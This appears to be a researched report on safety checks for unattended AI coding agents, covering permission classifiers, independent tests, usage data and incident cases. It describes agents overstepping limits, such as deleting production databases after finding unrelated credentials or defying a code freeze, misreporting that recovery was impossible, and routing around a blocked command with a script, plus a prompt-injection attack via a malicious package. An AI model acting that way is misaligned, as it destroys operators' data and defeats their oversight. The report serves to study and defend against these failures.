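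Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He describes a malicious third-party package whose instructions tell the agent to run a helper program before the tests. The helper steals whatever data it can reach. Running a helper program is a normal part of testing, and Willison doesn't see how any version of auto mode could protect against this attack. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

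### Independent evaluations

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 requests for server and deployment work. Each request made the user's aim clear but was vague about the action's target, extent or risk. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous ones.

Part of this was due to the decision order, which lets file edits inside the project skip the classifier. These edits made up 36.8% of the 253 actions. The classifier checked the other 160 actions but still missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

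Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous requests, so they don't think their 81% contradicts Anthropic's 17%. Misreading vague consent was also the main weakness Anthropic had found. The 81% is therefore a poor estimate for ordinary work, but it should worry anyone who gives an agent one vague instruction and leaves it running overnight. The experiment dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since added more rules.

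Willison's objection is about harm hidden inside a program the agent runs. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested a version of this with 102 tasks in which the user asks for a routine job and the project's tool also deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The dangerous tasks ended in harm 71.6% of the time without any approval step and 62.7% of the time with auto mode. A check that receives only the request and the command can't distinguish the dangerous task from its twin, so it tends to allow both or block both.

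In a broader set of 682 tasks, covering harms such as leaked passwords and deleted data, 19.7% ended in harm when the agent ran without approval and 14.8% when it ran with auto mode. Wu and colleagues used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier, so these figures don't measure auto mode as Anthropic sells it. The runs without approval also used different agent software. Wu and colleagues were comparing auto mode with their own system, Caper.

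Caper runs each shell command before deciding whether to keep its effects. It saves a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command with the network disabled, and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. A model compares this record with the user's request. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves, and otherwise restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

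The clearest comparison is between two sets of runs in Claude Code with the same agent and the same approving model.

| Share of tasks that ended in harm | Built-in auto mode classifier | Caper in its place |
|---|---|---|
| 102 tasks with a harmful tool | 62.7% | 6.9% |
| 682 broader tasks | 14.8% | 10.0% |

The report on the command's effects also reduced false blocks. In Wu and colleagues' own agent software, the approving model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins when it had only the conversation and the command, and 1.0% when it also had the report. The timing of the check mattered too. Another system in the comparison showed the agent its file changes after each command and relied on the agent to undo any damage. Under that system, 35.3% of the tasks with a harmful tool still ended in harm.

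Caper suits commands whose effects stay inside the container, such as building a program or migrating a local copy of a database. It can't try out a real card payment this way, because the payment would fail without network access, and if the network were on, the shop would charge the customer before the model had decided.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a narrower check. Codex keeps the agent in a sandbox, and a second model reviews only requests that would otherwise need a person's approval, mostly requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits. Unlike Claude Code's classifier, the reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and the results of its tool calls. These can show where a job number came from, but they can also contain an attacker's text. Codex stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews.

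*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates how auto-review works inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and need no review. The reviewer approves 713 of the remaining 720 and denies seven. After four denials, the agent finds a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stops to ask the user, and overnight it would have to wait until morning for an answer.

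In a sample of real requests, the reviewer approved 99.1%. This rate shows how seldom it interrupts the work but doesn't measure its safety, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. The safety figures come from synthetic cases, in which it denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections. The prompt-injection figure covers only three categories of attack and falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer mostly allowed those extra cases because they weren't serious enough to block.

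The miss rates for overeager actions, 9.7% for OpenAI and 17% for Anthropic, can't be used to rank the two products because OpenAI made up its cases while Anthropic collected real ones. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security. Their testers found that it wrongly approved some commands, and it never reviews what an agent does within the sandbox's limits.

### The risk per night

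A miss rate doesn't show how often an operator will suffer damage, because that also depends on how often the agent attempts something dangerous. Suppose the shop's agent takes 400 actions a night, one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the check misses 17% of the dangerous ones. The chance that any given action is both dangerous and unblocked is 0.001 × 0.17 = 0.00017. The chance of at least one such action in a night is:

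1 − (1 − 0.00017)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 6.6%

Over 250 nights, the agent takes 100,000 actions. About 100 of them are dangerous, and about 17 get through.

Only the miss rate was measured. The number of actions and the share of them that are dangerous are assumptions, and the result changes a great deal with that share.

| Share of actions that are dangerous | Miss rate | Chance of an unblocked dangerous action per night | Expected number in 250 nights |
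|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 17% | 0.7% | 1.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7% | 2.8% | 7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 6.6% | 17 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 81% | 28% | 81 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% (no check) | 33% | 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 49% | 170 |

Using 17% also assumes that the shop's dangerous actions resemble the 52 in Anthropic's sample. The programmer can lower the risk by making her request specific, which should make her consent harder to misread, and by withholding credentials the task doesn't need, which leaves fewer dangerous actions possible.

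The formula treats each action as independent, but an agent that misunderstands its task may attempt several dangerous actions in one night, and a classifier that misreads the user's consent once may do so again. Such clustering wouldn't change the expected total of 17, but it would concentrate the damage in fewer, worse nights.

How much harm those 17 actions do depends on whether the shop can reverse them. If they all damage files that the programmer can restore from a snapshot, she loses some working time. If instead one unblocked action in 20 is irreversible, such as publishing customers' addresses, the shop should expect 0.85 irreversible actions in 250 nights. If these occur independently, the chance of at least one is about 57%.

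## What records of real use show

The estimate that 17 dangerous actions would get past the check in 250 nights depends on an assumption about what share of actions are dangerous. Records of real use might supply the true share. But users choose their own tasks and settings, so a difference between groups with different settings may come from the people or the work rather than the setting.

### How long agents work alone

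Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records of Claude Code sessions, which the company can follow from start to finish, and a sample of tool calls from its public API, through which other companies' software uses Claude. The company could only analyse the API calls one at a time.

Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell slightly, while the number of users doubled. Anthropic found no sudden jumps when it released new models, and infers that the rise came partly from people giving the agent longer tasks as they came to trust it.

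These figures cover only interactive sessions, so they leave out the scripted and scheduled runs that are most likely to last all night. They also predate auto mode. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's website, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Part of that increase is to be expected, because the previous default stopped to ask for approval.

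Agents also stop on their own to ask questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, 35% of its stops offered the user a choice between approaches, 12% asked for missing credentials or access, and 11% asked for approval or confirmation. Nobody answers these questions when an agent runs overnight. An agent that waits loses a few hours, but one that continues without an answer may choose the wrong approach or look for the credentials itself.

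### What users approve

Anthropic also found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The data cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of the study, in February, had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been readier to trust the agent from the start, so the difference may not mean that people grow more trusting with experience.

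Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that they were watching the work and stepping in when needed. Watching may let them stop an agent after its first mistake, which an operator who is asleep can't do.

According to Anthropic, by mid-2026 users were approving 97% of permission prompts but only 61% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. The company suggests that many people click through prompts by reflex, but the 97% alone doesn't show this. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user who refuses only dangerous actions will approve 99.9% of prompts. The lower figure for plans doesn't settle the question either, because people can reject a plan when they just prefer another approach. The experiment with 1,053 testers is stronger evidence of inattention, since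 every tester saw a command that deserved refusal.

Many users had already removed most of the permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the bypassPermissions sessions ran inside a container, where the mode is much less dangerous.

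On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In October it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow on the same plans. A session in auto mode is therefore no longer a sign that the user decided to trust the agent.

### The 0.8% of actions that can't be undone

Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API. It reports that 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, and that 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

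Claude made these judgements by classifying each tool call from the call itself and its context, including the earlier conversation. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers couldn't read the underlying records, but they checked the classifications against internal data where they could. In those checks, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share of calls with human involvement is probably below 73%. Claude also couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test, and Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest actions were tests.

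In a sample of this size, 0.8% is about 8,000 irreversible actions. At the same rate, the shop's agent would take about three irreversible actions a night out of 400, or 800 over 250 nights. The user would presumably have wanted most of them, such as a reply to a customer's question. The 0.8% can't replace the assumed share of dangerous actions, because that share has to exclude harmless emails and include reversible mistakes that do serious damage.

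The average also combines agents that differ widely. Nearly half of the sampled calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit the same files dozens of times. Anthropic notes that sampling by tool call gives such agents more weight than agents that need only a few steps. An agent that mainly emails customers could have a far higher share of irreversible actions.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied reports from people who lost files. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% were unrecoverable, and 42% of all the reports involved harm outside the project folder. Both the 40% and the much lower 0.8% can be right, because people seldom report a file that they restored in a minute. Of the users who reported when they noticed the damage, 83% noticed at once. That is easier for someone at the keyboard, and an agent left alone could keep working on top of the damage.

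*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) confirmed 547 safety problems among 16,586 GitHub issues about coding models and agents, or 3.3% of the issues. This doesn't give a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many runs produced those issues.

### Comparing harm under manual approval and auto mode

Anthropic has also compared harm in real sessions, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of the harm, from overwriting a scratch file (0) through deleting rows from a production database (7) to leaking a company's entire source code (10). The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

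Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

The 6.3% is a share of only the sessions that the software flagged as suspicious, so the share among all sessions could be far lower. Flagging can also make the modes look different when they aren't. For example, both modes could cause the same amount of harm while the software flags more sessions in auto mode, perhaps because the agent does more in each one.

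| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The software could equally have flagged fewer sessions in auto mode, and then the published figures would understate auto mode's advantage. We can't tell without the number of sessions and the flagging rate for each mode.

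Users also chose which mode to use. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and an engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode for that kind of work. If many people do the same, manual sessions will include more work in which an agent can damage a production system, and therefore more production-level harm, even if the two modes are equally good at preventing it.

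People who let Anthropic use their data may differ from those who refuse, particularly from companies with confidential code. The grading model can also make mistakes, for example about whether a vague request covered a deletion. The comparison gives no sign that auto mode is worse than manual approval, and its result is consistent with the experiment on testers. To measure the effect of the mode itself, Anthropic would have to assign it at random and count harm in all sessions, including those the software didn't flag.

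### One company's merged and reverted changes

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied what happens to code after an agent writes it. They followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told staff to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, and the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI.

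Human reviewers could not keep up with the pull requests, and the share they reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company still merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, and the share that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) declined slightly.

He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If the agents had been breaking the product every week, the company would probably have undone many more of their changes. But the number of bad changes can grow even when the revert rate is flat or falling. In the study, reverts per developer grew an estimated 1.4-fold while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold. A developer who once opened 100 pull requests, including five reverts, would now open 180, including seven reverts. The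 revert rate falls from 5% to 3.9%, but customers encounter seven bad changes instead of five.

Programmers also often repair a bad change with a new one instead of reverting it. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests as a whole. He and colleagues can't tell how many of these fixes repaired new AI-written code and how many fixed old problems. They found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

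People don't revert code until they notice a fault in it, so if the shop's faulty patch gives some customers a second order free, it counts as a success in these figures until someone checks the accounts. The figures also leave out any damage the agent did while writing the code. The label for AI-written code doesn't show whether a person approved the agent's commands, so the study can't isolate unattended runs.

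*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) suggests that reviewers help keep reverts low. Developers reverted AI-written changes about 0.9 times as often as human-written ones. Before release, however, the AI-written changes drew 1.92 times as many review comments that had to be resolved, and failed to build about 1.3 times as often. A team that stopped reviewing such changes couldn't assume its revert rate would stay the same.

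### Later defects in open-source projects

Several studies use AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub up to mid-2025. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for later changes that repaired a merged agent pull request. They identified bug fixes to the same files within 30 days, then had human reviewers and a language model check whether each one repaired the earlier change. Of the merged agent pull requests they could follow for the full 30 days, 22.9% had a possible fix and 4.5% had a confirmed one. Within the same projects, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests as for human ones (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

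*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) measured reverts over 90 days and found that only one of the five agents, Devin, did clearly worse than humans. The two studies also rank the agents differently.

| Agent | Confirmed fix within 30 days | Revert within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 5.2% | 11.4% |
| Devin | 3.7% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 3.5% | 12.5% |
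| Claude Code | 3.2% (63 pull requests) | 10.5% |

Codex had the highest rate of confirmed fixes but the lowest rate of reverts, about half the human rate of 11.5%. The two rankings may differ partly because Kraishan counted reverts by searching for commits that had a revert-style message and touched the main file in each pull request. Such a commit may have undone someone else's work. When Takerngsaksiri and colleagues checked their own file-based matches, only about a tenth were real fixes. Developers also give different agents different jobs, so neither column ranks the products fairly.

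How long code lasts is no better as a measure of quality. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines from merged pull requests and found that developers didn't change agent code any sooner than human code. But a line may last because it works or because nobody has looked at it. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) tracked problems that AI tools had introduced into 6,299 GitHub repositories and found that 22.7% were still there in the latest version. Most of the problems it found were poor style, but some were security risks.

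The AIDev studies cover agents from 2025, and current models may do better. Across these studies, most merged agent code needed no visible repair within a few months. For an operator who plans to merge without review, the changes that did need fixing matter more than the overall rate. About half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week, when a bad change could already have reached customers.

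### What companies now let agents do

At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers leave agents working overnight on the measurements used to evaluate its driving software. An agent studies cases the software missed, proposes a change, runs experiments and tries again. One engineer, Kai Zhou, told Vorwerck that he started an agent at 10 p.m. and it worked until 5 a.m., leaving him three pull requests to read in the morning. The task suits an unattended run because the agent can use a score to check whether each change helped. Nuro's engineers also use fixed rules to block the most dangerous commands, such as deleting whole folders. When Claude reviews a colleague's code for Zhou, he turns auto mode off and checks each review before it goes out.

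Other companies in Vorwerck's article set similar limits. Gusto routes its agents' connections to outside tools through a proxy that restricts their permissions. At the healthcare company Garner Health, engineering manager Evan Magnussen set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails. Anthropic chose these customers for an article promoting auto mode, so their examples show what is possible but aren't evidence of how such runs usually turn out. Gusto found that about 10% of its session records since mid-May contained a blocked action, and Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But we don't know how many of those actions were dangerous, so we can't tell how many of the blocks were mistakes.

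Amp, which makes a coding agent, gives its own agent much more freedom. The programmer Thorsten Ball wrote in November 2026 that the agent can release code to production, watch the release, turn on feature flags (switches that activate parts of a program), send emails and grant customers credits. He said it can do everything he can except write to the database.

That limit stops the agent from deleting a table directly, but code that the agent releases may still write to the database once it is running. As a reader commented under Ball's post, a feature flag can also send live data through code that has never handled real traffic. The limit doesn't cover emails. Ball is enthusiastic about the arrangement but gives no count of errors.

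An agent at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek starts work without being asked. The French technology site Clubic reported in November 2026 that the agent reads the engineers' group chats and tries to reproduce every problem they mention. If it finds a simple solution, it submits a fix on GitHub, and otherwise it stays silent. DeepSeek has published a more restricted prototype, Super-agent, which acts only when an authorised team member asks or a written rule allows it to.

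A complaint in a chat can start a run of an agent like this, possibly without anyone having decided what the agent should be able to access for that job. Super-agent runs in the cloud and controls the developers' computers, which hold their unfinished code and credentials. DeepSeek's engineers warn that an attacker who broke into Super-agent's servers, or misled the agent through prompt injection, could take over every connected machine. The engineers are still looking for a way to let the agent use credentials without being able to read them.

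Many developers want limits on agents in exchange for giving them more freedom. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 59% of the answers about granting more autonomy asked for agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible. One developer wanted to decide what an agent could access, change, delete or deploy "without having to supervise every action". Developers who found monitoring most demanding were also more likely to say they approved code they didn't fully understand.

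## Case reports: damage to the operator's own systems

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of an agent's actions that are dangerous, but several operators have described in detail how an agent destroyed something of theirs and what made recovery possible. Most of these accounts come only from the person who suffered the loss, and early news coverage often reported data as lost that its owner later recovered.

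### Replit: the agent was wrong about recovery

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was testing Replit, a platform with its own coding agent. The project was under a "code and action freeze", which should have prevented any change to live systems, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. Fortune reported that the agent still ran commands on the live database and wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

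The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. He recovered the data by hand anyway, and concluded that the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. Unless an agent has tried a recovery, its statement that recovery is impossible is only a guess. A person who believed the guess, or an agent working alone at night, might start rebuilding in the same database and overwrite data that a rollback could have restored.

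The agent also wrote that it had panicked when its queries came back empty. A language model will produce an explanation whenever someone asks for one, but the explanation may not match what led to the command. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, is a better source for what happened. He confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and he called this unacceptable. Replit then began to separate development and production databases automatically and started work on a planning-only mode. The freeze during Lemkin's test therefore seems to have been an instruction to the agent that nothing in the software enforced.

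### PocketOS: one request, nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database during a routine task in staging. When a credential didn't match, the agent looked for another and found a token in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token to send a single request to Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, to delete the storage volume that held the database. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups.

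When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If so, the deletion was an honest mistake about the target, but the reply is no more reliable as evidence than the one at Replit. The deletion request is not in doubt, because Railway also published it.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be restricted. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he says that every Railway token can do everything. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He says the company already offered tokens limited to one workspace or project, but Crane's covered the whole account, and the page for creating tokens didn't make the difference obvious. Crane was therefore wrong that Railway had no narrower tokens. But Abdelwahab describes limits on where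 a token works, not on which actions it allows. Managing domains on a live service presumably requires access to the production project, so even a narrower token might have been able to delete the database.

They also give different accounts of the backups. Crane wrote that Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, which left him with a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Railway's statements don't make clear which copy its engineers used for the recovery.

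Railway's dashboard gave customers 48 hours to cancel a deletion, but deletion requests sent directly to its programming interface, like the agent's, took effect at once. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked for help after losing a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS's deletion. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent. PocketOS therefore had no reason to count on getting its data back. Under Waghmare and Sufi's classes, the deletion was hard to recover at best, because PocketOS needed another company's help.

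Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests like the agent's. The delay protects an operator who checks the next morning, but may not protect one who takes the weekend off. If an agent deletes a volume at 4 p.m. on a Friday, the operator has until 4 p.m. on Sunday to notice.

#### When it happened and what came back

The deletion took place on the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026. In a post the next day, Crane said it had happened "yesterday". In an ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib (2026) calls Sunday the day after the incident, but Sunday was the day after Crane's post.

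Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. So does the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents. The figure probably comes from Crane's post, which appeared a little over 30 hours after the deletion. By then PocketOS was running again on the three-month-old copy, but its customers were trying to serve people whose bookings were missing.

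Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had recovered the data, about two days after the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) shows his announcement dated Monday, possibly because of a time zone difference. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say the recovery took 30 minutes, but they count from when Cooper got involved. Crane's first post is inconsistent about when that was, because he quotes an early reply from Cooper and later complains that Cooper has not responded publicly.

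The OECD entry still lists "significant data loss". That was true on Saturday, but Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back, and Crane confirmed the recovery. Nobody outside the two companies appears to have checked whether it was complete. But Crane had good reason to complain if it wasn't, so his agreement with Railway is fairly strong evidence that it was.

#### Cursor, Anthropic and the critics

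Crane blamed Cursor, whose advertised protection against destructive commands failed to stop this one. Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Others blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. ACS, the Australian Computer Society, quotes his answer: "Didn't give it access, it found it." The distinction matters little to an operator, because the agent could read the file that held the token.

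The agent also had written rules. The one it quoted to Crane forbids destructive Git commands unless the user asks for them. The deletion was a request to a hosting company, not a Git command, so following that rule literally would not have prevented it.

### Grigorev: 2.5 years of records, lost for a day

In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a new website to Amazon Web Services (AWS) when the agent deleted the platform behind his online courses, which held 2.5 years of homework, projects and scores. Grigorev reports in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that AWS restored the database 24 hours later.

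He used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers, networks and databases. Terraform lists what it manages in a state file, and its `destroy` command deletes everything on that list. The damage took five steps:

1. Claude advised a separate setup for the new site. Grigorev refused, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, and added the site to the setup that ran the course platform.
2. He was on a new laptop, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began creating duplicates. Grigorev stopped it partway.
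3. He told Claude to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied his old Terraform folder, including the real state file, to the new laptop.
4. Claude unpacked that folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. Claude proposed `terraform destroy` as simpler than deleting the duplicates one by one. Grigorev let it run, and Terraform deleted the live database, network and servers.

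Fortune (2026) names a setup mistake on the new laptop as the root cause. That mistake explains the duplicates, but `terraform destroy` became dangerous only when Claude swapped the state files. Before the swap, the command would have deleted only what Terraform had just created.

In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says he ran the agent with permission checks off and told it not to touch production. He was at the keyboard, saw the agent's proposal and thought it made sense. A permission prompt would probably not have saved the database, because he would have approved it. The words `terraform destroy` don't show what the command will delete, but Terraform can list the resources first. Grigorev now reads that list and runs the command himself.

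He had expected to restore a snapshot from 2 a.m., but AWS had deleted the snapshots along with the database. He upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill, and the support staff found a copy that he couldn't see from his account. One restored table alone contained 1,943,200 rows. He writes that without that copy, the records of the older courses would have been permanently lost.

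Grigorev now keeps backups that neither the database nor Terraform controls. Every night, a program also builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a query on it. This gives more assurance than a list of completed backups. AWS's event log still showed that the 2 a.m. backup had been created, but when he clicked on the entry, he found nothing to restore.

### 48,218 files deleted through links

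In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer wanted to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data, and told Claude Code to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven jobs went well. The last involved rebuilding a test environment that contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location on the computer.

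If `test\prices` is a junction that points to `work\prices`, deleting everything inside `test\prices` deletes the contents of `work\prices`. Removing only the junction leaves the real folder untouched. The agent's cleanup reportedly deleted files through a junction, removing about 55,550 when only about 7,300 were meant to be deleted.

The cleanup also destroyed most of the project's local Git data. The index survived, so Git could still list thousands of files, but it couldn't restore them because their stored contents and the project's history were gone. The developer seems to have had no copy on GitHub or any other remote host. Commenters suggested file recovery software and Windows snapshots, but TechRadar doesn't report whether the developer recovered anything.

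This account has the weakest evidence. It rests on one Reddit post, which has since been deleted. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* puts the file deletion at 103 seconds but says only that it "allegedly" happened. The mechanism is plausible even if the numbers are wrong, and anyone can test it on a folder of unwanted files. Making the live files read-only for the agent would have stopped the deletion. So would limiting the agent to the test folder, provided the sandbox checked where each junction led.

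### Amazon's Kiro: a dispute about the cause

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had been involved in a 13-hour interruption at AWS in December 2025. According to the newspaper, engineers let Kiro make changes, and it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a role with misconfigured access controls, and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. It said the interruption affected, in one region, a single service that customers use to track their cloud spending. It also said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to production.

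These accounts are largely compatible. The newspaper describes what the agent did, and Amazon explains why it was able to do it. An engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment too, but Amazon's reply doesn't show that an engineer would have chosen to. The newspaper's sources were anonymous and Amazon sells Kiro, so it is hard to conclude more without a published log of the run.

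### Incidents and near misses inside Anthropic

Anthropic has published short descriptions of actions by agents that its own staff were using. The first three below come from a list of past incidents. The last three come from Anthropic's announcement of auto mode as the default, and the classifier blocked those actions.

| Situation | What the agent did or tried to do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misinterpreted an instruction | It deleted branches on the shared Git host | Happened |
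| Task not described | It uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster | Happened |
| Task not described | It attempted migrations on a production database | Attempted; Anthropic doesn't say whether any took effect |
| An upload to an internal drive failed | It tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site | Blocked |
| A long session | It tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of containers) and queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of GPUs | Blocked |
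| A user asked for read-only access to billing | It chose a role with full control of the cloud account | Blocked |

Anthropic doesn't report how much damage the first three incidents did. Deleted branches are easy to restore if a colleague still has a copy. The engineer could revoke the uploaded token, although that wouldn't undo anything someone had already done with it. The training jobs would have been a bigger loss, since a stopped job has to repeat all the work since its last saved state.

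### The recurring pattern

The four cases with the most detail have much in common.

| Case | What the agent could reach | Link between test and live systems | Backups | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | The live database | Development agent could change production data | Recovery worked | Do nothing without approval |
| PocketOS | The whole hosting account | Token found during staging work also covered production | Customer's backups went with the volume; the host recovered the data | No destructive Git commands |
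| Grigorev | All the systems in one Terraform setup | New site and course platform shared a setup | Snapshots went with the database; AWS had a hidden copy | Don't touch production |
| 48,218 files | The live working files | 614 junctions | Local Git history, apparently no remote copy | Leave the originals alone |

Denying the agent the ability to change live data would have prevented the damage in all four cases. The written instructions failed for different reasons. At Replit, the agent acted against a clear order. In the Terraform and junction cases, the agent may have been trying to follow its instructions and deleted the wrong thing by mistake, which better wording can't correct.

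Blocking particular commands has a similar weakness. Grigorev recalls a post about an agent that couldn't run a deletion command, so it wrote a Python script that did the same thing. Withholding credentials for the live system works regardless of which command the agent tries.

How long the damage lasted depended on backups. PocketOS and Grigorev got their data back because their hosting companies held copies that neither the customer nor the agent could delete. Neither operator had known about those copies, so the recovery was partly luck. Backups in a separate account would have given them the same protection reliably.

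Several of the dangerous actions also came just after an obstacle. At PocketOS a credential didn't match, and inside Anthropic an upload failed. Grigorev's agent turned to `terraform destroy` after some of the duplicates wouldn't delete cleanly. An operator could have the software end an unattended run when a login or deletion fails, before the agent looks for a workaround. This would waste some nights on harmless errors such as an expired password, but those are much easier to fix than a missing database.

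### Mechanisms, but no frequencies

The PocketOS deletion is enough to show that a token created for managing domains could delete a production database, and Railway changed its software because of it. But as with Anthropic's incident log, nobody has counted the runs in which nothing went wrong, so the case doesn't show how often such deletions happen.

People also seldom report damage they quickly repaired, so most published cases would involve poor backups even if few accidents did. At PocketOS, a single request deleted both the data and the backups, which is a reason to store backups separately even if it happened only once.

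Counting news reports would make the problem worse. ABC News, Computing, Tom's Hardware, the Australian Computer Society and the OECD all covered the same nine-second deletion. Some reports also appeared before the data was recovered, so a count of permanent data losses could include temporary ones.

These cases also can't show whether unattended runs are more dangerous than supervised ones. Grigorev was watching and let the command run. In Crane's case, the deletion took nine seconds, so even an alert person could hardly have interrupted it. His presence helped mainly afterwards, because he contacted Railway within ten minutes. If the agent had been running unattended at 3 a.m., nobody would have done so until morning.

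## Case reports: harm to people outside the operator

Crane and Grigorev had chosen to use an agent, decided what it could reach, and could ask their hosting companies for help when it went wrong. The car rental firms that relied on PocketOS had done none of this but still had to serve customers whose bookings had disappeared.

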